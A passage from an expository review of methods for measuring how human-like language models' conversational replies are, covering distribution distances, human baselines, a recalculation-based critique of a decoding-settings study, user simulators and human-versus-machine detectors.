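Researchers can also ignore the pairs and compare all the human turns with all the model's turns. *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026) does this for whole dialogues, using Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often each politeness strategy, intent and style of interaction occurs in real and synthetic collections. It measures the length of turns and dialogues separately, to check that a model's behaviour hasn't improved while the form of its dialogues has got worse. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan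 distance, for categories such as emotion, and Wasserstein distance for length and errors. It also checks whether simulated users change their behaviour from one subject to another as real users do, since a simulator could match the overall share of sad messages but produce them as often about cooking as about bereavement.

To calculate the Wasserstein distance between two equally large sets of scores, the researcher sorts both sets from lowest to highest, pairs the scores in order, and averages the gaps within the pairs. In the blandness example, the bland model's distance from the human turns is 0.50 and the varied model's is 0.01. Cross-entropy ranks the two models in the opposite order.

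Models with different faults can have the same Wasserstein distance. Suppose four turns written by people score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the model's four turns all score 0.4. The model's average is right but its scores don't vary, and the distance is 0.2, the same as for the model that was always 0.2 too warm. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of whether language models can simulate people's business decisions, therefore splits the gap into a difference in averages and a difference in spread. It warns that changing a model can correct the average without reproducing the variety of human behaviour.

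Comparing whole sets has the opposite weakness to comparing pairs, because a model can score almost perfectly by consoling people at random. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) points out the same problem with images. A program could ignore the picture it is supposed to reconstruct and output a random natural one. Its outputs would look perfectly natural as a group but would be very far from the originals.

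*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that this conflict is general. A program that restores damaged images must trade closeness to the originals, however it is measured, against matching the distribution of natural images. The trade-off is steepest near the extremes, so if the restored images are already very close to the originals, the program can get them slightly closer only by making them look much less natural. Guessing Colin's reply from Ruth's message is a similar task, because the message doesn't determine the reply. This suggests that researchers should report both a paired score and a comparison of whole sets, since a model tuned to do well on one may do worse on the other.

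### How far apart two people would be

Every paired score depends on what one person happened to write. Trait scores allow for different wording, but not for a friend who would have reacted differently. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) adds that comparing a model's reply with a single human reply can favour models that give generic answers such as "I don't know".

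In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's texts differ when they start from the same input. They compared translation, text simplification, storytelling and conversation, and found that conversation varied most in words, grammar and meaning. For the 1,028 conversations, some annotators wrote several alternative replies each and could make sure that they differed, which may explain part of the variation.

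Some messages allow a much narrower range of replies. When one speaker said he had to take a business call, all five human replies were short versions of "sure, go ahead". DialoGPT, a small and now long outdated model, produced replies such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend". A score that is good for one message may therefore be poor for another, and a researcher with only one human reply to each message can't tell whether a given score is good or poor.

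For this reason, Giulianelli and colleagues check whether the distances between model and human texts look like the distances between pairs of human texts, rather than treating any single human text as a target. Ideally, the model differs from a person about as much as another person would.

The same idea works for trait scores. Suppose another friend of Ruth's would have sent a reply with an empathy probability of 0.70. Compared with Colin's 0.40, that reply has a cross-entropy of 0.865. The model's 0.947 is not much worse, though it looks poor next to the 0.673 that an exact copy of Colin's reply would get. One friend's reply is weak evidence, so a reliable baseline would need many pairs of human replies.

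Scoring a second person also shows whether the measure favors the bland model. In the earlier example, suppose that a second person's turns have outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 and match the first person's only half the time. Their cross-entropy would be about 2.31, or infinite if the outputs were exactly 1 and 0. The bland model's 0.693 is lower, so the measure would rate the model as more human-like than a human. That result should make researchers suspicious of the measure, and they can only discover it if they score a second human.

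Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, built the yardstick into their measures. Their 248 human conversations were role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller about a jersey bought online, and they had four language models act out the same dispute 250 times each. For several kinds of behaviour, they calculated the average Jensen-Shannon measure between two human conversations and between a human conversation and a model's. The gap between these two averages was the model's score:

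$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\overline{JS}_{\text{human-human}} - \overline{JS}_{\text{model-human}}\right|$$

Human conversations differed from each other by 0.127 on average in their use of strategies such as appealing to interests, rights or power. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap was 0.018 and GPT-4.1's was 0.103. For a group of word categories that included politeness, human conversations differed from each other by 0.179 on average, and the models' gaps were between 0.036 and 0.046.

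The formula ignores the sign, so a model also loses points if it is closer to people than they are to each other. In the blandness example, if half of the human pairs matched, two people would differ by 0.347 on average. The gap would be 0.131 for the bland model and 0.012 for the varied one. But the gap alone doesn't show whether a model is too far from people or too close. Kwon and colleagues also looked at variation directly and found that anger rose and fell in more varied ways in human disputes than in the models'.

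The interpretation of a score can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared how people and models labelled political speeches. The total variation distance between the combined models and the people was 0.49, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Two groups of people differed by 0.45, and randomised labels differed from people's by 0.75. The models were therefore about 87% of the way from random labels to the level of agreement between people.

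*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeatedly split people's questionnaire answers into two halves and measured the Wasserstein distance between the halves as a baseline for judging models. For a questionnaire about belief in a just world, this distance was 0.05, with a range of 0.02 to 0.09. The models' answers were usually further from the human answers, with an average distance of 0.19 across many set-ups, although some set-ups came as close as 0.04. A researcher who reported only one set-up could make the models look either human or nothing like people, depending on which one they chose.

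A model's score can also be measured against the spread of human scores. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that play the user of a chatbot, subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation. It does this for the variety of the model's vocabulary, but the same method would work for empathy. A result of 0 means that the model matches the human average, so a model that is average in every conversation would do very well. To detect this, readers have to look at the spread of the model's results, which *MirrorBench* also reports. The paper also runs its LLM judges on pairs of human texts and pairs of model texts, to see what scores they give when there is no real difference to find.

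*Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems* (2026) places a system between human conversations and a set of "distractor" conversations that it should not resemble:

$$100 \times \frac{d(\text{system}, \text{distractor})}{d(\text{system}, \text{human}) + d(\text{system}, \text{distractor})}$$

$d$ is a version of Wasserstein distance. A system that is 0.1 from the human conversations and 0.3 from the distractors scores 75. The scale is easy to read, but the score depends on the choice of distractor. A new group of people would probably score a little below 100, and scoring such a group would show how high a score we can reasonably expect from a system.

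Finding a suitable second human is hard when the conversation is private. Researchers would have to ask other people to reply to Ruth in Colin's place, as Ivey and colleagues did with conversations between people and chatbots. A stranger wouldn't know that Ruth hates being fussed over, or that she and Colin always go for drinks after bad news. Strangers' replies would probably differ from Colin's more than another close friend's would, so using them as the standard of comparison would make the model look too human-like.

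## An experiment on decoding settings, step by step

Furniturewala and colleagues developed their scores to find out whether changing how a chatbot selects words makes it more human-like. They kept the model the same and changed only the decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. They reported that two kinds of setting helped and a third made no difference, but the scores in their appendix give these findings little support.

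### How decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a model writing for Colin has written "ugh," and now gives "sorry" a probability of 0.40, "that" 0.25, "man" 0.15 and "no" 0.10. Thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.10.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, which here is "sorry". Hugging Face, which makes a popular library for running open models, warns in its guide *Text generation strategies* that greedy decoding can make long outputs very repetitive.

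*Top-K sampling* keeps the K most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and picks one at random. If K is 2, the model writes "sorry" 62% of the time and "that" 38% of the time. *Nucleus sampling*, also called top-P, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least P. If P is 0.7, the set needs three tokens, because the probabilities of "sorry" and "that" add up to only 0.65. The set is smaller when a few tokens have most of the probability and larger when the probability is spread over many tokens.

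*Beam search* extends several partial replies at once and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. With two beams, it keeps both "sorry" and "that" as possible first words. If the most likely word after "sorry" is "about", at 0.30, and the most likely word after "that" is "sucks", at 0.80, then "that sucks" has an overall probability of 0.20 and beats "sorry about", at 0.12. Greedy decoding would miss "that sucks" because it keeps only the most likely first word, "sorry".

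*Temperature*, written T, changes the probabilities before any sampling takes place:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding because the most likely token stays the same.

Top-K sampling with K = 1 and nucleus sampling with P = 0 both leave only the most probable token. They are therefore equivalent to greedy decoding, which makes them a useful check on the experiment.

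### Models, conversations and measures

The experiment used two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The base version only continues text. The Instruct version was further trained for dialogue, on more than 10 million human-annotated examples according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*.

For casual chat, the researchers took 2,640 conversations of 5 to 125 turns from BOLT. For negotiation, they took 5,357 of the Craigslist conversations, each with 5 to 28 turns. They gave each model the opening turns of a conversation and asked it to write the next speaker's turn, then repeated this through the conversation.

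The paper doesn't make clear whether the model then saw the person's real turn or its own. Suppose the model, writing for Colin, asks Ruth whether she'd like to talk through her next steps. If the next prompt contains that question, the model's turn for Ruth will answer it, while the real Ruth was answering "drinks later?" The generated and real conversations would then diverge further with every turn. The paper also doesn't give the prompt or explain how the researchers stopped the base model from continuing into the other speaker's next message.

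Each turn received six scores. Four were the cross-entropies for politeness, negotiation, self-concept and empathy. The fifth, "verbosity", was the absolute difference in length between the two turns, and the sixth was semantic similarity, measured with BERTScore. Lower is better for every score except semantic similarity. The verbosity scores range from 0.141 to 0.240, so the researchers must have rescaled the lengths in a way they don't describe.

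### The reported results

Furniturewala and colleagues scored each setting by its percentage improvement over greedy decoding at a temperature of 1, averaged over the six measures, both models and both sets of conversations. Using two beams gave the largest improvement, 3.82%. They concluded that low values of P also help, that K shows no trend, and that the best choice is probably a low P combined with a small number of beams. They didn't test that combination, which Hugging Face's *Generation* lists as a separate method.

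The appendix gives six scores for each model and, for P = 0.5, an average improvement of 3.73% for the base model and 1.40% for Instruct. Averaging the percentage changes in the six scores gives 3.84% and 1.39%, so the researchers evidently used this method, with small differences due to rounding. But in their main table, alignment is 1.80% worse at P = 0.5. The table below applies the appendix's method to every setting.

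| Setting | Reported change | Recalculated from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 beams | 3.82% | 3.2% |
| 4 beams | 1.37% | 2.6% |
| 6 beams | -2.33% | -0.9% |
| 8 beams | 0.21% | -1.3% |
| P = 0 | 2.35% | 1.1% |
| P = 0.5 | -1.80% | 2.6% |
| P = 0.6 | 1.85% | -1.6% |
| P = 0.7 | 2.50% | -1.3% |
| P = 0.8 | -5.66% | -3.4% |
| P = 0.9 | -3.09% | -0.2% |
| P = 1 | -2.67% | -1.2% |
| K = 1 | 1.64% | 0.3% |
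| K = 20 | -3.21% | -4.5% |
| K = 30 | -5.02% | -3.7% |
| K = 40 | -1.19% | -2.2% |
| K = 50 | -1.33% | -1.4% |
| K = 60 | -0.55% | 0.3% |
| K = 70 | 2.99% | 1.5% |

The columns needn't match exactly, because the researchers may have calculated percentages for BOLT and Craigslist separately before averaging them, while the appendix only has scores for the two combined. But whether a setting helps shouldn't depend on which of two reasonable ways of averaging is used. The paper singles out P = 0.6 and P = 0.7 as the best values of P, and both are worse than the baseline in the recalculation.

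The recalculated results for K show a clearer trend than those for P. Alignment improves at every step from K = 20 to K = 70, and the reported figures also mostly rise. A larger K allows more unlikely words, so if the trend is real, it is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep P low. If the trend is due to chance, the 3.82% for two beams might be too, since the reported figures for K vary by eight percentage points.

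Beam search also affects the two models differently, although the appendix describes their trends as identical. Instruct improves by 2.2% with two beams, 3.1% with four and 4.4% with six, while the base model gets 6.3% worse with six.

### Two runs that should match the baseline

K = 1 and P = 0 should reproduce the greedy baseline, with a change of 0%, but the paper reports improvements of 1.64% and 2.35%. The appendix shows large differences in the underlying scores.

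| | Stated baseline | K = 1 | P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, negotiation | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| Base model, empathy | 0.661 | 0.624 | 0.621 |
| Base model, verbosity | 0.174 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| Base model, semantic similarity | 0.553 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Instruct, verbosity | 0.232 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Instruct, semantic similarity | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

Some variation is normal even without sampling. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that many commercial models don't give fully repeatable outputs at a temperature of zero, because of tiny rounding differences in hardware arithmetic. Hugging Face's guide shows two greedy runs of the same model that diverge after "It's loud and energetic" because one stores intermediate results less precisely. Differences like these might explain the gap between K = 1 and P = 0.

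Random drift is a poor explanation for the gap between the baseline and the K = 1 and P = 0 runs, because it wouldn't give both runs the same values, 0.481 for one model and 0.640 for the other. The two runs behave like the same method, as they should, and the baseline behaves like a different one.

The baseline may have used sampling by accident. Hugging Face's library uses greedy decoding by default, but a settings file that comes with a model can override this. The *generation_config.json* in a copy of Llama 3 8B from the user amew0 turns sampling on, with a temperature of 0.6 and a P of 0.9. *Welcome Llama 3* gives the same values as the defaults in Meta's own code. If the researchers loaded a model with such a file and didn't switch sampling off, their "greedy" baseline was moderately random. But this doesn't explain why the base model's semantic similarity is higher at the baseline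 than at any of the other 18 settings, where it ranges from 0.440 to 0.534. A different prompt, length limit or set of conversations could also be responsible, and we can't tell from the paper.

Whatever the cause, every percentage in the study depends on this baseline. The recalculated gain from two beams falls from 3.2% to 2.3% if K = 1 is the true greedy run, and to 1.2% if P = 0 is.

The library's defaults could affect the other results too. Hugging Face sets K to 50 whenever sampling is on, unless the user or the model's settings file changes it. Furniturewala and colleagues blame the poor result for P = 1 on the least likely words in the vocabulary, but if they left K at 50, the model could not have sampled those words.

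### Self-concept scores that barely move

The Instruct model's self-concept score stays between 0.665 and 0.668 at all 19 settings, including the baseline. This is close to 0.693, the score when the classifier gives the model's turn a probability of 0.5, which favors neither label. Instruct's replies did change between settings, since its empathy score ranges from 0.504 to 0.570, but decoding might still not affect how the model expresses autonomy, competence and relatedness.

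The classifier may have been unsure about most turns. If it gives a person's turn a probability of 0.385, even an exact copy scores 0.666, so that score could come from either a near-perfect match or a useless comparison. A programming error could also produce scores like these. Some software functions for cross-entropy expect raw scores, which they convert to probabilities. If a researcher gives them probabilities instead, they convert these again, and a probability of 0 becomes 0.5. Any label absent from the model's turn then adds 0.693, whatever the person wrote. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the paper doesn't include the classifier's outputs, which would show whether it did.

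The base model's scores are odd in a different way, because they go down and up as K increases. They are 0.669 for K = 30, 0.612 for 40, 0.668 for 50, 0.598 for 60 and 0.612 for 70. Something other than K probably changed between runs, since an average over thousands of conversations shouldn't vary this much by chance, and it's hard to see why 40 and 60 would help when 50 doesn't.

The same suspicion applies to two beams, four beams and P = 0.5, the three settings with the best recalculated averages. The base model's verbosity scores for them are 0.141, 0.141 and 0.147, while every other setting scores 0.174 or higher. Their self-concept scores are also unusually low. If these three runs had a different length limit, for example, that alone could have given them the best averages.

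### Averaging six unlike measures

A percentage change depends on the starting score. The base model's negotiation score is 0.102, so an improvement of 0.01 counts as about 10%. The same improvement in self-concept, which starts at 0.661, counts as 1.5%. The average therefore gives most weight to the measures with the smallest scores, although there is no reason to think they matter most. The table breaks down the recalculated result for two beams.

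| Measure | Base model | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Negotiation | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-concept | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Empathy | -0.8% | -0.9% |
| Verbosity | 19.0% | 4.7% |
| Semantic similarity | -15.9% | 2.7% |
| Average | 4.2% | 2.2% |

Nearly all of the 3.82% improvement comes from negotiation cues and length. The psychological measures (politeness, self-concept and empathy) hardly change, improving by an average of 0.3%, and empathy gets slightly worse in both models. The base model's replies also move much further from the human ones in meaning.

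It would be better to report the six measures separately, each with its uncertainty over several runs. A researcher who needs a single number could divide each change by the typical difference between two people's replies to put all six in comparable units.

The researchers analysed the measures separately only in regressions that control for the model and the dataset. The regressions showed no significant effect of K. The coefficients for P were positive for politeness, negotiation and verbosity. According to the paper, a positive coefficient means better alignment, so a high P would be better, which contradicts the main conclusion. The coefficients for the number of turns were negative for the same three measures, which would contradict the paper's claim that alignment improves as conversations get longer.

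Both contradictions disappear if a positive coefficient means worse alignment. That would be the case if the researchers ran the regressions on the raw scores, where higher is worse for these measures, and then misdescribed the sign. The appendix only partly supports this explanation. Instruct's verbosity score gets worse as P rises, from 0.203 at P = 0 to 0.220 at P = 1, but its negotiation score gets slightly better. Beam search had a positive coefficient for negotiation and a negative one for verbosity, so whichever way the sign is read, more beams improve alignment on one measure and worsen it on the other.

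The paper also has some smaller slips. Furniturewala and colleagues say they will report results for temperature but don't, and one caption refers to Llama 2. They presented the study at a workshop in Bangkok in August 2024, and no correction or published reply seems to have followed.

### Later evidence on decoding

The finding that holds up best is that decoding affects the base model more than Instruct. In the recalculation, Instruct's averages range from -2.3% to 4.4%, and the base model's from -6.7% to 4.2%. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, offer an explanation. They measure a model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens it has to choose from:

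$$B = e^{\bar{H}}$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's choice at each token. If the model were always choosing between four equally likely tokens, $B$ would be 4. Training a model to be a helpful assistant made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and in some cases reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. With so few plausible tokens left, how the software chooses among them matters less.

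Yang and colleagues tested this on science and maths questions by moving from a temperature of 0.6 and a P of 0.9 to unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1. Accuracy fell by 31% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 20% for Instruct. For the larger Llama 3 70B, it fell by 19% for the base version and 3% for Instruct. Small Instruct models therefore remain fairly sensitive to decoding, at least on questions with a right answer.

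Changing the settings may also do little to make a model's replies more varied. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), none of the three alternatives to plain sampling at a temperature of 1 made an instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers less alike. But all three restrict the model's choices further, so they were unlikely to add variety, and a temperature above 1 would have been a better test.

Direct comparisons with people are still rare. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) tested temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 in the same 199 contexts and detected no effect on any of its five main measures, one of which counted expressions of empathy and hedges. This comparison is cleaner than the 2024 one because it used the same contexts at each temperature, though it could have missed a small effect.

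*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) did find effects of temperature, but they differed by model. It measured how far each step in a sequence moved in meaning from the previous one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to people at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.90. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled them at 0, 0.15, 0.60, 0.75 and 1, but not at 0.30, 0.45 or 0.90. This irregular pattern may be partly due to results falling just above or below the threshold for statistical significance. Either way, it gives no reason to expect one setting to make every model more human-like.

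The accuracy of the measuring tool can also depend on the decoding setting. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B rated replies by GPT-2, a much older model. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.165 for low-temperature replies, 0.372 for medium and 0.264 for high. The groups were small, so these figures are uncertain. But if trait classifiers behave the same way, a score could change with the setting because the classifier's accuracy changed, even if the replies are no closer to human ones.

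In a 2025 paper in *Conversations* that cites the 2024 study, Jaidka's group (Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka) used BOLT again but altered the model's internal activity instead of its decoding. They calculated the average difference between the base Llama 3.1 8B's activations for emotional and neutral texts, and added it to the activations while the model processed a conversation. Replies steered towards emotional support contained slightly more words associated with joy (0.135 compared with 0.125) and more first-person pronouns. Niranjan and colleagues call this more human-like, but they compared the steered replies only with unsteered ones. They didn't compare them with what the people in BOLT had written, so steering could have made the replies either more or less like those people's.

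## Comparisons that use many measures or a trained detector

A model's reply can match a person's in empathy, politeness and self-concept and still be five times as long. Some researchers therefore compare many properties of the two texts at once. Others train a classifier, called a detector, to distinguish human-written from machine-written text, and use its accuracy as the measure. The detector can use any difference between the two, so these researchers don't have to decide in advance which qualities matter.

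### Twenty-one measures and a human benchmark

Ivey and colleagues ran a broad comparison in 2024 with WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and a chatbot, usually GPT-3.5. They gave a model the person's opening message and the chatbot's answer. The model then had to write the person's next message, or indicate that the person would stop there. Nine open models did this for 2,000 English conversations with 46 different prompts, which produced 828,000 simulated replies. (The team had written 50 prompts but dropped four that often gave unusable output.)

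One of the 21 measures was whether the conversation ended. The other 20 covered vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style, and included politeness, which a classifier scored. For each of these 20, the researchers calculated the correlation between the real and simulated messages.

Most of the correlations were low (below 0.2), but twelve of the researchers also did the task themselves, and on many measures they did no better.

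| Measure | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Sentiment | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Length | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Meaning (sentence embeddings) | 0.13 to 0.15 | -0.01 |
| Breadth of grammatical structure | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Capital letters | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Ending the conversation (F1) | 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.15 for politeness is therefore close to what a person can achieve when guessing a stranger's next message. The human correlations come from only 293 messages, so each could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. An error of that size could explain the small human lead on politeness but not the large one on capital letters.

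When the measures are averaged within each category, people clearly beat the models only on grammar. The gap in capital letters doesn't show in the style average because capital letters are only one of nine style measures, and people did worse than the models on some of the others.

The models did worst at ending the conversation at the right point. They continued it between 87% and 99% of the time, and all nine did worse than a program that stops at random half the time. A trait classifier can't detect this fault because it compares the model's turn with the person's, and a person who has stopped writing leaves no turn to compare.

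The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. The best prompt asked for a brief, casual message that didn't thank the chatbot. The worst asked the model to imagine itself as an actor in a play and a character in a novel set in the 1800s. The correlation for politeness was 0.22 with the best prompt and 0.10 with the worst. However, the best prompt had an F1 score of only 0.02 for ending the conversation, so a researcher who compared only the text of the replies would have chosen a prompt with which the model almost never stops.

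In a further analysis of 100,000 conversations, the models matched people better when the person's first message was polite and had few typos. Such messages resemble a model's writing. The same model could therefore seem more human-like in a study of polite, careful writers than in a study of people who are less polite and make more typos.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones still say too much. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) also compared real WildChat users with simulated ones. Real users used a median of 34 words per requirement conveyed, while GPT-5.6-Sol used 83. In conversations of up to six turns, real users stated 56% of their requirements in their first message, while two other recent models that were simply prompted to act as users stated 70% to 77%.

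Differences like these can distort tests of AI systems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated customers were so cooperative that AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), researchers gave models profiles of the users they were playing. The profiles made the models' messages more realistic and raised the correlation between simulated and real users' ratings of AI maths tutors from 0.61 to 0.77.

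### Training a detector

The accuracy of a detector has a precise meaning. If half of the texts are human-written, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best possible detector is right with probability

$$a = \frac{1 + TV}{2}$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation distance between people's texts and the model's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a detector is right 85% of the time on new texts, the distance is therefore at least about 0.70. But an accuracy near 50% doesn't show that the texts are alike, because the detector may be poor.

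People are often poor at telling whether a speaker is a person or a machine. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), judges read conversations and decided which each speaker was. They recognised 66% of the people and 47% of the machines, an average of 57%, and simple machine-learning classifiers did much better. These judges could only read the conversations, whereas other judges who asked the questions themselves told GPT-3.5 from a person every time.

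*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to test how well nine open models imitate social media users. Most of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. The prompt described a particular user, and each model wrote one-sentence replies in that user's style to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers then trained BERT to separate these replies from human ones. Its accuracy on replies it hadn't seen was never below 85%.

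They next tried to make the models harder to detect. Describing the user's personality and interests to the model made little difference, but showing it ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the detector's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10 points. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier. Finally, they had each model write 20 replies and used a second classifier to choose the one that looked most human, which usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. Even then, the detector was right 70% to 80% of the time, which is high for single sentences. A detector that could read several replies from the same account would probably do better.

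Base models were harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions, and the 70-billion-parameter model was no more human-like than the small ones. The study didn't test any frontier models, so it can't show whether much more capable models have the same problem.

Pagan and colleagues also counted words in 194 categories, such as affection and aggression, and tested which categories differed between people and models. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B were among the hardest models to detect but differed from people in more categories than most models did. Better prompts removed many of the differences, but those that remained often involved emotion. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion still differed on Reddit.

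A model can therefore be relatively hard to detect without matching people's emotional tone. If a model is slightly too cheerful on average, the difference may be far too small to identify any single reply as the model's, but still show up clearly when average trait scores are compared over thousands of replies.

### Sounding human and matching the reply

Pagan and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the person said. They measured how well a model did the latter by calculating the cosine similarity between embeddings of the model's reply and the person's, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The table shows the median for each way of producing a reply.

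| Method | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the user only | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Set-up that was hardest to detect | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Same set-up, most human-looking of 20 replies | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Same set-up, closest in meaning of 20 replies | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The set-up that was hardest to detect lowered similarity by only 0.02 to 0.06. Choosing the most human-looking of 20 replies then lowered it hardly any further, as the second and third rows show. The most human-looking reply was also the closest in meaning to what the person wrote in about 5% to 10% of cases, and chance would give 5%. If the two qualities were opposed, they would coincide less often than chance. They seem to be nearly unrelated, so someone who can keep only one reply has to choose which quality to favour.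 Choosing the closest reply also requires the text the person wrote, which a real chatbot never has.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that they had already fine-tuned on real users' messages. They trained one to match the content of what the user wrote, and the other to write messages that an LLM judge couldn't tell from the user's, given examples of the user's earlier messages. Both copies improved on the starting model, and their messages were about equally similar in content to the real ones. In chats, the second copy was clearly harder to tell from the user.

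The researchers then asked 360 people to choose which of two messages the real user had written. In chats with AI assistants, people picked the second copy's message over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the copy trained on content. On Reddit the figures were 50% and 52%, too close to separate the two copies.

So training a model to sound human needn't make it worse at matching content. However, similarity had little room to fall here, because one version of the model trained to be indistinguishable scored only 4.7 out of 100 for similarity on chats. The result is also compatible with the proof in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, because a model far from the limit can still improve on both goals.

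### Sixteen statements with weights

A detector like BERT doesn't explain its decisions. Hasan and colleagues designed HAL, short for Human Aligning LLMs, to detect machines from qualities that people can read and check. They used 557 Turing test games, in each of which a judge had one conversation with a person and another with a model. The human judges had correctly told the person from the model 54.6% of the time.

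The researchers gave both conversations to GPT-5, which had to pick the human and list its reasons. It was right 64.8% of the time. They grouped its reasons into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style". GPT-5 then read each conversation separately and rated its agreement with every statement from 1 to 5. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives each statement a weight and adds up the weighted ratings:

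$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the rating for statement $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. A higher score means the speaker is more likely to be human. This simple model was right 77.5% of the time on games not used to fit it, and 77.1% of the time with only the 16 statements whose weights were furthest from zero.

It also worked on 146 medical conversations from another study, half of them with human patients and half with a machine. The AUC was 0.907, so a random human conversation would score higher than a random machine one about 91% of the time. This test was probably easier, because the machine was the much older GPT-3.5. The human conversations also came from just 13 people playing patients.

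Some of the weights look wrong.

| Statement (shortened) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief and casual, without over-explaining | 1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Sometimes impatient, ends the chat quickly | 0.26 |
| Casual slang and abbreviations | -0.22 |
| Playful humour | -0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | -0.43 |
| Niche cultural references | -0.50 |
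| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | -0.73 |

In the table, natural phrasing is a sign of a machine. This may be because the ratings are correlated. A regression weight shows the effect of one statement when all the others stay the same, but a conversation that GPT-5 rates as casual will usually get a high rating for natural phrasing too.

Suppose people average 4.5 for brevity and 4.0 for natural phrasing, while models average 3.0 and 3.5. Brevity then adds 1.5 × 1.37, or 2.06, to the human lead, and phrasing subtracts 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.36, even though people score higher on it. The negative weight means only that, among conversations with the same ratings on all other measures, the more idiomatic ones came from models more often. Perhaps models told to sound casual write short, sloppy messages that are still a little too fluent.

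The weights are therefore useful for detection but shouldn't be read as a description of how people talk. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights make the individual statements harder to interpret and suggest testing methods that restrict the weights.

### Differences that readers miss

If judges can't tell a model from a person, the two may write alike, or the judges may be missing the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They used answers to questions about short stories rather than conversations. The stories involved, for example, lies or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 judges each read one story and two correct answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and had to pick out either the machine's answer or the person's.

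The researchers measured sensitivity with $d'$, which separates the ability to tell the answers apart from a habit of choosing the first or second one:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is how often judges choose the first answer when it is right, and $F$ is how often they choose it when it is wrong. The function $z$ converts each proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. If $H$ is 0.75 and $F$ is 0.25, then $d'$ is 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. The table also shows the approximate accuracy of a judge with no preference for either position.

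| Judge | Machine answers by | Finding the machine's answer | Finding the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to spot than GPT-4's. GPT-5 itself could spot them easily, so they still differed from human answers in ways that people weren't using well. When GPT-4 had to tell a person's answer from its own, it usually chose its own as the human one, because it took greater length as a sign of a human.

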